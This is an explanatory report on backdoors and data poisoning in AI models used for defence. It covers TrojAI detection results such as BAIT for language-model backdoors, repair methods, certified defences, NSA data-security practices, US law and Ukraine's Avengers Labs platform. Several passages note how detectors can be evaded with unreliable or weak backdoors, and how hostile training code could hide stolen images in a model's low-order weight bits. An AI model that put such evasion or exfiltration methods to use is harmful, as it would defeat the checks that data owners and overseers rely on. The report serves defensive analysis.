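Inverting a trigger is especially hard in a large language model because the trigger could be almost any phrase. The Purdue team's program, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead. It tries each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a particular continuation. A model trained to respond to a trigger with a particular sentence tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word. BAIT reached an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model detection rounds.

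Yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Each backdoor in that test used a fixed phrase to produce a fixed response, and had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took the four programs that had scored perfectly and ran them on models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst program did about as well as guessing. The researchers had only 12 such models, so the exact scores mean little. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors had barely affected detection. An attacker targeting many drones can still find an unreliable backdoor useful.

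### Why the methods did not carry over

A program that did well in one TrojAI round often did badly in the next. NIST took three rounds that all involved image classification and ran the programs from each round on the models from the others. One team's programs did well on the models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The programs had partly learned the peculiarities of a round instead of the general signs of a backdoor. Later tests showed that many were very sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained a model and how large a step they used for each update.

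Trigger inversion on images relies on changing pixels slightly and observing the effect, but a word can't change slightly into another word. To use the method on text, the teams represented each word in the trigger as a mixture of all possible words, then gradually narrowed the mixture down to one.

Weight analysis is difficult when networks are trained from scratch, because two of them can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, which makes comparing them weight by weight meaningless. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of networks that read handwritten digits. But sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one set of fine-tuned networks, whose units were already in the same order.

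Some methods did carry over. A program that inspected simulated agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a changed one, without any adjustment. Combining programs from several teams worked better than using those from any single team, at least in the two rounds where the testers tried it. But results in one domain are a poor guide to results in another, and the programme's tasks did not include recognising radar pulses or thermal images. The owner of a radar classifier would have to build its own test models to find out which methods work.

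### Natural Trojans

Natural Trojans are backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies sites in aerial images. In its training data, schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. It may then mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An adversary who discovered this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it, and a stolen copy of the training data would make the weakness much easier to discover.

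These natural Trojans can cause false alarms, because a program that searches for triggers may find them too. In nine of the first 12 TrojAI rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models set off false alarms in at least half of the teams' best programs. In several rounds, the models that did so had received more training against evasion attacks than the other clean models, so this training may make false alarms more likely. The testers found only a correlation, and it did not appear in every round.

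Researchers at Johns Hopkins University then looked for natural Trojans directly, by searching for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining patches worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of attack.

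That distinction holds for the backdoors in the test, which the testers had designed to be reliable, but an attacker could evade it by deliberately planting a weak one. A better clue may be what the pattern changes inside the model. The Purdue team's program Ex-Ray compares these changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. A pattern that makes the model mistake tanks for trucks by imitating wheels is probably natural, while one that relies on something neither tanks nor trucks have was more likely planted. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing program by 17 to 41 per cent.

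An owner would want to fix a weakness whether or not it was planted, since an adversary can exploit it either way. But only a planted weakness is a reason to investigate the supplier.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

The most dependable repair is to discard the model and train a new one on clean data, such as a copy the owner digitally signed before the attack. The owner has to know which data is clean and have enough of it. If the fault came from a public pretrained model, the owner has to replace that too. A ministry with 2,000 secret thermal images can't recreate the ten million photographs used to train the public model, and a model trained on the 2,000 images alone would probably be much less accurate.

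Fine-tuning the existing model on clean images takes far less data, but earlier experiments showed that it can leave a backdoor in place. Researchers therefore often combine it with pruning, which removes parts of the network. One method removes units that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest to restore any lost accuracy. When clean data is scarce, however, a unit may be inactive because the sample is incomplete. If the sample contains no launchers under netting, the units that recognise them look as inactive as those behind a backdoor, and the repair may remove both.

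Another method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. It can work with 5 per cent of the training data. For the ministry with 2,000 images, that is only 100 images, and the model may start to memorise them.

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues compared 16 repair methods, most of them based on pruning or fine-tuning. They ran 122,236 experiments, covering eight attacks, three datasets and four types of network. Many methods gave some protection, but results varied considerably between settings, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better overall than two of the oldest. The researchers gave every method a small set of images known to be clean, which the owner of a poisoned military dataset might not have.

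### Filtering inputs while the model is in use

A model's owner can also try to stop triggers from reaching the model, instead of changing it. The simplest approach is to blur each image slightly, which can remove the fine, sharp detail that many triggers consist of. Blurring requires no clean data, but it could also obscure a distant vehicle that occupies only a few pixels in a thermal image, and it would not remove a large, plain trigger.

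A more elaborate filter from the research institute SRI compares a model's internal activity on a new image with its activity on a set of clean reference images. If the difference looks suspicious, the filter rejects the new image. The filter needs little clean data from the model's owner. Its decisions were right 90 per cent of the time with 300 reference images, 89 per cent with 100, 87 per cent with ten and 81 per cent with one.

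The filter works less well with unsuitable reference images. In a version that corrects the model's answer instead of rejecting the image, the attack still worked 18 per cent of the time with suitable reference images and 29 per cent of the time with images from elsewhere. The model's accuracy on clean images fell from 97 to 90 per cent. SRI also had to train the filter on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few military developers could assemble such a collection for their own sensors.

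When a weapon system rejects an image, the operator gets no identification at all. An enemy who can't make the system mistake a tank for a truck might settle for having the image rejected.

### Making a model forget

If an inspector has recovered a backdoor's trigger, the developer can train the model to ignore it by adding the trigger to clean examples and giving them their correct labels. In one set of tests on text models, this kind of repair reduced the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. The repair depends on recovering the right trigger, and a model may contain more than one.

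A method called selective amnesia (SEAM) can remove a backdoor even when the developer does not know its trigger. The developer first trains the model on clean images with random labels, which destroys both its normal ability and the backdoor, and then on a small set of clean images with correct labels. The model quickly regains its normal ability but should not regain the backdoor, because none of the images contains the trigger. This is risky when data is scarce, because the model may not recover its ability to recognise a rare launcher if the small set contains only two or three pictures of one.

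TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity, which combines how much of the backdoor is gone with how much accuracy remains:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × accuracy after ÷ accuracy before

Suppose a repair reduces the attack success rate from 96 to 12 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent. The repair's fidelity is (84 ÷ 96) × (81 ÷ 90) = 0.875 × 0.9, or about 0.79. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but reduced accuracy from 90 to 71 per cent would get the same score. The two models would perform very differently in use, so an owner needs to see both ratios.

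For language models, the score uses the result of a general knowledge test instead of accuracy. The best entry on a TrojAI leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of only 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model has no backdoor left.

### Certified defences

Most of these methods assume that a backdoor looks a certain way, and an attacker who knows the assumptions can design a backdoor that violates them. A certified defence instead comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer.

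One way to obtain such a guarantee is to train many separate models and let them vote. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 images into 50 groups of about 200, using each image's content to decide its group, and trains one model on each group. For a new image, 41 models vote "launcher" and nine vote "truck". Each image an attacker adds goes into only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing 15 votes would leave "launcher" ahead by 26 to 24, and changing 16 would produce a tie. The developer can therefore prove that adding up to 15 images, whatever they show and however the attacker labels them, can't change this result.

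The proof doesn't cover an attacker who adds more than 15 images, which is only 0.15 per cent of the dataset. It also applies to only one answer. If the models split 27 to 23 on a new image, that answer is guaranteed against only one added image. The proof shows only that the added images didn't determine the answer, which could still be wrong.

Dividing the data makes each model less accurate, especially on rare examples. If the dataset contains 40 images of a launcher under netting, about 45 per cent of the 50 models will have none in their training data (0.98^40). Using fewer, larger groups would improve the models but weaken the guarantee, because each model would have a larger share of the vote.

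Reese and colleagues point to another approach, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise during training so that small changes to the data have little effect on the result. Its guarantees typically hold only while the attacker's changes stay below a certain total size. More noise raises that limit but makes the model less accurate, as it does in differential privacy.

A guarantee also covers only the data that the developer divided or added noise to. If all 50 models start from the same public pretrained model and that model has a backdoor, the trigger could change all 50 votes even if the attacker added no images to the developer's dataset.

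## Which security practices are proposed for defence datasets, and what does each stop?

A poisoned model is hard to repair, so official advice focuses on protecting the data before training. *AI Data Security*, a May 2025 guide from the NSA and its partner agencies, lists ten practices for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. Most of the practices prevent theft or reveal tampering, but none can show that a recording was true in the first place.

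The table groups the ten practices and gives their effect on four dangers.

| Practices | Theft by an outsider | Theft by an insider | Tampering after capture | Data that was false when captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and append-only records | No effect | No effect | Reveal it | Help trace it once somebody finds it |
| Hashes and digital signatures | No effect | No effect | Reveal it | No effect |
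| Encryption, secure storage and trusted computers | Stop much of it | Little effect | Make it harder | No effect |
| Classification and access control | Make it harder | Limit how much one person can take | Limit who could do it | No effect |
| Privacy techniques | Reduce what the thief learns | Reduce what the thief learns | No effect | No effect |
| Secure deletion | Protects discarded drives | Protects discarded drives | No effect | No effect |
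| Risk reviews | Can find weak points | Can find weak points | Can find weak points | Help only if they cover how the data was collected |

### Recording where data came from

The first entry in a thermal image's provenance record might name the drone, the camera and the time. Later entries would name the labeller and anyone who cropped the picture. The NSA recommends an append-only record, which lets staff add entries but not change or remove old ones. Anyone who permanently alters an image, even by resizing it, has to store the new version as a separate entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's digital certificate. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

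The record is most useful after somebody finds a fault. Suppose the owner of 10,000 images learns that one contractor delivered false labels in March. The record shows which 600 images came in that delivery and, if it also lists training runs, which models were trained on them. Without it, the owner might have to recheck all 10,000. The record does not keep a thief out or show whether an image is true.

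A provenance record reveals what a dataset covers, so its owner has to guard it as carefully as the data itself.

### Keeping thieves out

Encryption scrambles data so that a thief who takes a drive from a contractor's office cannot read the data on it without the key. NSA recommends encrypting data while it is stored, sent between computers and processed, and names AES-256, a standard method with 2^256 possible keys. The agency also recommends certified storage devices and trusted computers, including secure enclaves, which isolate data while a program works on it.

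Encryption gives much less protection against someone with a valid login, because the system decrypts the files for that person. It would not stop a criminal with stolen login details or an employee such as Chenguang Gong, who copied sensor designs from a work laptop.

Access controls limit what each person can open. The NSA asks owners to sort their data by sensitivity and to adopt "zero trust", in which the network checks every request, including those from users already inside it. If a labeller can open only the 200 images assigned for the day, they can steal or alter at most 2 per cent of a 10,000-image set that day. Access controls don't prevent false labels within the day's batch, since choosing those labels is the labeller's job.

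Privacy techniques reduce what a thief can learn from the data or from a model. Masking, for example, replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. An air force could mask the coordinates attached to a radar recording, but it could not usefully mask the signal, because a model trained on a false pulse interval would learn to recognise the wrong radar. The guide also lists differential privacy and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering all the data in one place. NSA warns that the computing power required may limit their use.

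The last two practices are secure deletion and regular risk reviews. Before reusing or discarding a drive, its owner should overwrite it or destroy the key to its encrypted contents. This stops others from recovering the data from the drive, but a model already trained on the data may still leak some of it. Deletion is also hard to reconcile with append-only records, and the NSA accepts that owners will sometimes need to remove old material.

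The guide's rule of thumb for models already in use is that a slow decline in performance probably means conditions have changed since training, while a sudden one suggests an attack. The poisoning experiments give little reason to rely on this rule, since a backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged. An enemy could also cause a slow decline by putting out a few more decoys each month.

### A signed radar recording

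Hashes and signatures are the strongest protection against later tampering, since changing a file also changes its hash. Take an invented radar recording that consists of four signal strengths, 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy hash could multiply each number by its position, add up the results and keep the remainder after division by 97:

12 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 136, remainder 39

A computer stores 7 as 0111 and 6 as 0110. If one changed bit turns the 7 into a 6, the sum falls to 134 and the remainder to 37. The new code does not match the old one, which shows that the file has changed.

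An attacker could easily defeat this toy hash by also changing the 12 to 14, which would bring the sum back to 136. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, mix the bits so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

An attacker might still alter the recording and replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature prevents this. The aircraft's recorder signs the hash with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making a new signature requires the private one. NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. The signature check then fails if an outsider changes the data, and a revision made by an employee can be traced to them by their signature.

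Suppose an enemy parks a trailer in a field and transmits pulses that imitate a missile radar. An aircraft records the pulses accurately and digitally signs the file. An analyst mistakes the trailer for a real missile radar, labels the recording "missile radar" and signs the label.

| Check | Real radar, one bit changed later | Decoy, wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hash match? | No | Yes |
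| Is the signature valid? | No | Yes |
| Does the provenance record account for every change? | No | Yes |
| Did only authorised people handle the file? | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Is the label true? | Yes | No |

The system rejects the first recording, although one altered bit would hardly affect training, and accepts the second, which trains the model on false information. The cryptography works correctly in both cases, because a valid signature shows only that the recorder produced the file and that the analyst chose the label. NSA acknowledges the same limit in content credentials, which are signed notes about a media file's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a file is authentic but cannot by themselves establish that its content is true.

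### What ordinary security already covers

Sherman's (2025) paper for the Atlantic Council, *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, examines which risks to AI data are new. It covers seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software that connect models to other programs. Many of the risks to these components, such as theft of training images, are the same as for any other data, and organisations can deal with them using established access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption.

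The exceptions that Sherman names are poisoned training data and backdoors. Researchers are still developing the filters and network tests that these require.

Sherman worries, in part, that attention shifts too easily. Around 2018, policymakers in Washington worried mainly about who had the most training data, and by 2025 they worried about the theft of model weights. Sherman argues that treating each as a new AI problem leads organisations to overlook standard protections that many may never have put in place. The known thefts support this argument. For example, the hackers who broke into a US Navy contractor's network in 2018 needed no knowledge of machine learning to copy its files.

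Leakage from captured models is probably a third gap for military data, because securing the dataset does not prevent it. This is consistent with Sherman, who wrote of "at least" two gaps.

Sherman also advises buyers to know their suppliers, as banks must know their customers. A buyer should find out who owns the supplier, whether a hostile government could influence it and how it checks the data it passes on. If a university's website offers a set of test images, for example, the buyer should ask whether the university made them or lets anyone upload files. The NSA goes further and suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material.

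Such checks might expose a careless or hostile supplier, but they would miss the trailer in the field, because an honest supplier would pass on an accurate recording of it. A certificate that covers only known problems also leaves out any undiscovered backdoor.

### Catching a false recording

To recognise the trailer as a decoy, analysts have to compare the recording with evidence that the enemy did not control or did not think to fake, which a second type of sensor can provide. Suppose analysts accept 10 per cent of decoys as real when they have only the radio signal, and 20 per cent when they have only a thermal image. If the mistakes are independent, 2 per cent of decoys will pass both checks (0.1 × 0.2).

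A careful enemy would make the radio and thermal checks less independent, perhaps by putting heaters in the trailers with the most convincing transmitters. If half of the decoys that pass the radio check also pass the thermal check, 5 per cent of all decoys get through. The thermal check can also make analysts reject genuine data. If they reject a tenth of real radars because an engine was cold or cloud blocked the view, a set of 40 rare recordings shrinks to 36.

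A second labeller is a good check on the first. In the earlier example of 20 falsified labels among 10,000, a supervisor's spot check would find only one on average. A second person who labels every image without seeing the first answers, and is right 97 per cent of the time, would disagree with about 19 of the 20 falsified labels.

Honest mistakes also cause disagreements. If each labeller gets 3 per cent of the images wrong, the two will disagree on about 580 others, and an expert has to settle every case. Signed labels help by showing whether one person made an unusual number of the errors. But two people will often make the same mistake about a convincing decoy, so a second labeller offers little protection against a skilful enemy.

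Developers can also hold back part of the data to test the finished model. This reveals errors the model learned from wrong labels only if the test labels are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "launcher" recordings show decoys, and the developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 at random. About 20 of the test recordings will be decoys. A model that calls decoys launchers will be marked correct on all 20, so its mistake raises its score. A better test set would contain only vehicles identified by other means, such as inspecting the wreckage. Even 50 confirmed launchers and 50 confirmed decoys would make the problem obvious.

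NSA recommends that the training and test sets not overlap, and warns that near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. Near-duplicates are common in video, since two frames taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. A developer can keep them from ending up in both sets by putting all the video from each flight in one set or the other.

For data from the web, the NSA suggests relying on agreement between many sources. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to corrupt a large number of them. Sensor data rarely comes from so many sources. A single aircraft may have made the only recording of a radar's wartime mode, and nobody can check it against another recording until the radar transmits in that mode again.

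In the same guide, NSA also advises adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them, so that the model "forgets" them. This works when false examples only shift an average. In later research, however, extra clean text did little to protect the language models that Souly and colleagues tested, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

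### The Air Force's golden record

The US Air Force is putting some of this advice into practice with a "golden record", a central copy of training data that it protects separately from the rest. Different parts of the service would run their models on this copy, and the Air Force would monitor it so that nobody could poison or change it. Darek Kitlinski, the chief technology officer of the service's personnel directorate, described the project at a conference, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*.

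Kitlinski's directorate deals with staffing, and GovCIO Media's account mentions no sensor data, but the same arrangement could work for radar recordings. After a suspected attack, the owner could compare the hashes of working copies with those of the golden record to see which files had changed. The owner could also retrain a poisoned model on the golden record.

However, a golden record also preserves any errors that go into it. If the mislabelled trailer is already in the data when the Air Force approves the central copy, the monitoring will protect the false label along with the true ones, and every team that relies on the copy will train on that label. The Air Force would need to check labels most thoroughly before data enters the record and allow signed corrections afterwards. A central copy also gives a thief one place to look.

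### Which requirements are binding?

The joint guide is not binding. In its announcement, NSA (2025) only encouraged the Defense Department, its contractors and the owners of national security systems to adopt the practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the guide, so it is official but non-binding advice in Britain too.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, binds the Pentagon. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave it 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must cover data leakage, tampering with models and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing and auditing. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on gaps in its existing protections. The section does not require it to publish the policy or the report. Congressional Research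 Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning among the risks that the policy must address, but the section does not mention it by name.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, insider threats and data theft. The framework applies to AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and, explicitly, to the data used to develop them. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules to make companies that develop, store or host these systems follow the framework.

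*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that neither step has a deadline. The Pentagon only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. The section obliges the Pentagon to act, but it will not bind contractors until the procurement rules change.

It is also unclear how much protection a small sensor model would get. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may not include a classifier that recognises a dozen radars. However, the act also requires security in proportion to the risk that theft or tampering would create. By that standard, a dataset containing an enemy's wartime radar mode deserves strong protection even if the model is small.

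A standard contract clause already requires contractors to protect defence data in general and to report cyber incidents. Companies that hold "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts but does not classify, must also meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. These rules matter because contractors keep a good deal of valuable data outside classified networks, as the 2018 Navy theft showed. The NIST requirements are meant to keep information confidential, so a company could meet them all while storing thousands of false labels.

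The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme would have made independent certification a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July. Companies now assess themselves against the 110 requirements every three years and confirm each year that they still comply, according to the Pentagon's *About CMMC*. Government assessors will examine only selected companies. A company that falls short on some requirements can still qualify if it closes the gaps within 180 days.

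MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) reports the Pentagon's statement that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, replied that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. Both have a stake in the answer, since the Pentagon wants new suppliers quickly and The Cyber AB exists to support outside assessment.

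More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a Pentagon consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies also complained that officials mark controlled information inconsistently. Inconsistent marking is a particular problem for training data, because combining recordings can make them more sensitive, and a contractor may not know which rules apply to the collection.

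Many companies seem to be continuing with CMMC certification despite the pause in Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of contractors surveyed were still working towards certification or already had it. The survey came from Redspin, which employs certified assessors, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms to the programme in October.

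Congress may add to these rules. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft of the next defence act, would set up a programme for reporting and fixing faults in the Pentagon's AI. This could create an official record of poisoned datasets. The draft would also create a framework for deploying models faster. In mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

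In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that its own staff must follow. NATO members agreed in 2021 on principles for the responsible use of military AI, including reliability and traceability. These are political commitments, and each member decides what they mean for its own datasets.

### The cost of secrecy

Tight controls can leave a model with too little data and slow its updates. To address this, Congress directed the Pentagon in section 1513 to weigh the security benefits of new rules against any slowdown in AI development.

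Restricting who can share data can make models worse, which is easiest to see when the data is rare. If four units each hold ten images of a launcher under camouflage netting and are not allowed to share them, each unit trains a model on ten images instead of all four training one on 40. Fewer people also see each image, so someone who knows the vehicle is less likely to notice a wrong label.

Small, separate datasets are also easier to poison. Three false images would do as much harm to one unit's set of 10 as 12 would to the shared set of 40, according to the formula for the simple launcher classifier. A rule that makes theft harder can therefore make poisoning easier, and an owner who considers only theft will set the controls too tight.

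Training on secret data can also make the model secret. NSA advises owners to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If an armed force applied this principle to training, one secret recording would make the whole model secret, and perhaps too sensitive for a cheap drone that the enemy might capture. The force could train a second model without the recording, but a drone carrying that model might then fail to recognise the recorded radar.

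Staff who can't do their work within the rules may go around them. Captain Daniel Rogers, the US Coast Guard's deputy chief data and AI officer, said that members of the service had uploaded "terabytes" of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT to save time, because the Coast Guard had no tool of its own. GovCIO Media does not say what the data was. This suggests that a ban without a usable alternative can expose more data than a less strict rule would.

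The objection that these practices take too long is weaker, at least for the automated checks. A computer can verify the hashes and signatures of 2,000 new images in minutes, which protects them against later tampering. A second labeller who spends ten seconds on each image needs about five and a half hours. Protecting against staged recordings takes much longer, since confirming from wreckage that a launcher was real could take weeks. A force that updates its models every few days, as the US Navy can for undersea targets, has time for second labels but often not for confirmation on the ground.

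One compromise is to admit new data after the quick checks and finish the slow ones later. If analysts discover after two weeks that an object labelled as a missile radar was a trailer, the provenance record shows which model versions were trained on it, and the owner can withdraw those versions and retrain. Until then, the force would be using a model trained on a false example. It might accept that risk for software that suggests targets to an analyst, who can check them, but not for a drone that attacks on its own.

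## Can sensitive data be used for training without being handed over?

An owner who doesn't want to send data to a company can have the company send its model instead. The model trains on the owner's computers, and the company gets back the trained model but not the data. Ukraine already trains drone software this way, and the Pentagon has discussed something similar for language models. This makes the data harder to copy, but the trained model may still reveal information about it, and the owner has to run the company's code on computers that hold the data.

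### How Ukraine's platform works

The Ukrainian archive introduced earlier as Avenger Labs (the country's defence ministry calls it Avengers Labs) holds about five million annotated frames. These are single images from videos, not whole videos as UNIAN described them. They come from tens of thousands of combat flights, but at 30 frames a second they would make only about 46 hours of film. Most reached the archive through DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system.

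Developers send the platform their code for training and testing a model, and the training takes place there. The ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself."

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, officials check that an applicant company's owners and managers have no ties to Russia, that the company does no business in Russia or the occupied territories, and that it is not under sanctions. The company then signs a licence agreement. The rules come from a cabinet resolution of 12 March 2026, which the law firm Asters describes as the procedure for an experimental project.

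Companies get only the data they need, while the government keeps control of the full database, according to an article by the US think tank CEPA. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, explains that a company building an interceptor for Russia's Shahed attack drones needs thousands of images of Shaheds but none of tanks or trenches. If that company turned out to be hostile, it could not have copied the tank images.

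The ministry also removes identifying details from the data and delays its release, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. But Russian crews keep adding cages and improvised armour to their vehicles, so a model trained on these older images may not recognise a newly modified tank.

A separate system, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026. It holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly to train interceptor drones, and runs on Palantir's software. Every developer must undergo a security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The announcement does not explain what Palantir's staff can see. At first only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom because the data was so sensitive, Gosselin-Malo reported. By June more than 100 of them had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100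 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

### Opening the platform to allies

Ukraine announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could train their models on its battlefield data. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that a platform allowed this without giving away sensitive data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). In return, Ukraine expected better autonomous weapons sooner. In April it announced a partnership that would give German partners access to data from DELTA and other systems, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

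Britain's agreement with Ukraine followed on 24 August, when the two countries' leaders signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. Both governments call Britain the first international partner to get access to Avengers Labs. According to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the platform itself.

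A month later, Britain's defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to propose uses for the platform. The first competition is for models that help drones keep working when they lose contact with their operators or satellite navigation. Proposals must meet both defence ministries' requirements, and the winners get access only after Ukraine completes its export-control procedures, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Britain is also considering using the data for target identification and for software that supports commanders' decisions, a defence source confirmed in Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026).

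The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* promises researchers "unparalleled access" and calls the platform a goldmine, but does not mention the ban on downloads. It also describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, which will protect a British defence site from protesters and spies. This is a very different purpose from shooting down Shahed drones. Drone images seem of little use for it, so the project may rely on other data that Ukraine shared in another way. Once a model or product has left the platform, Ukraine depends largely on contracts to control what people do with it.

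### Official assurances and independent evidence

Almost everything known about the platform's security comes from the two governments. UNITED24 Media reports that the platform follows NIST guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. It does not name the guidelines or the firms, and it acknowledges that these measures do not guarantee protection from breaches. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* (March 2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine dated the platform's creation to earlier that year, so it can hardly have a long audit history.

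The press coverage repeats the officials' statements without testing them. No journalist or outside researcher appears to have made an authorized attempt to extract images from the platform and published the result. Such a test would be much better evidence than a statement that copying is impossible.

There is better evidence that companies use the platform. LB.ua reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on it and that three of the resulting products are in combat. These figures also come from the ministry, but the British government has presumably looked into them, since it plans to send its own companies.

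The quality of the models is harder to judge. The ministry reports that a system trained on the data finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in drone video. It doesn't give a false alarm rate, which is needed to interpret that figure because a system that marked every object as a target would find 100 per cent of them.

### What can leave with the model

A company that trains a drone model on the platform has to take the model away to run it on the drone. Russian forces can capture the drone and study the model for traces of its training data. The ban on downloads does not address this risk. Ukraine could reduce the risk by adding noise during training, as in differential privacy, but the model might then miss more targets.

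The company's code creates another risk, because it must read the images to learn from them. A hostile developer could write a program that trains a working model and also hides copies of images in the model's parameters. Suppose a model has ten million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number. Changing the last eight bits of each number would barely affect how well the model works, so an accuracy test would not reveal images hidden there. Those bits add up to 80 million, or ten megabytes, enough for 100 compressed images of 100 kilobytes each.

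The ministry could erase those bits by rounding the numbers before it releases the model, but a program can hide data in other ways. A stricter rule would limit companies to training programs written by the ministry and let them choose only the settings. This would block much of the hostile code, but also many of the new designs that Ukraine hopes to attract. Ministry staff could also read every program line by line, if companies agreed to reveal their trade secrets. Officials have publicly described checks on the companies, but not on the code or the finished models.

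The checks on companies cover owners, managers and business ties, so they would not catch an employee like Chenguang Gong, who copied sensor designs from an American employer. An employee could also plant a backdoor in the company's own model without stealing anything or altering the archive. The ministry could protect the archive itself by letting submitted programs read the images but not change them.

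Keeping the images from developers also makes honest mistakes harder to find. If analysts label an inflatable launcher as a real one, a British engineer who can't open the image can't catch the error. The arrangement requires the developers to trust Ukraine's labels and Ukraine to trust their code.

Test results also reveal something about the data. A developer who learns that a model finds 95 per cent of tanks by day but 40 per cent of launchers at night can guess that the archive contains few launchers filmed at night. Developers need such results to improve their models, so the ministry can't simply withhold them.

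### The Pentagon's plan for classified training

In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to a US defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon would first test how well models perform when trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and data that anyone could buy.

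| | Avengers Labs | The Pentagon's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls or owns the data? | Ukraine's defence ministry | The Pentagon |
| Which company staff can see it? | None directly, according to officials | People with security clearances, in rare cases |
| What trains on it? | Mostly models for drones | Copies of large commercial models |
| Where does the trained model go? | Into weapons that an enemy may capture | Probably onto classified networks |
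| Is it in use? | Yes | It was still under discussion in March 2026 |

The American model could stay in guarded buildings, which would make capture much less likely. The more immediate danger is that its own users could learn secrets from it that they aren't allowed to see. A security clearance does not entitle someone to see everything at that level. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and people may see only those they need for their work.

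These limits can be kept if the model reads documents without learning from them. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the documents that the analyst may open and gives what it finds to the model. A model trained on the documents has no such separation, because training adjusts the same parameters for every report and no set of them belongs to one compartment.

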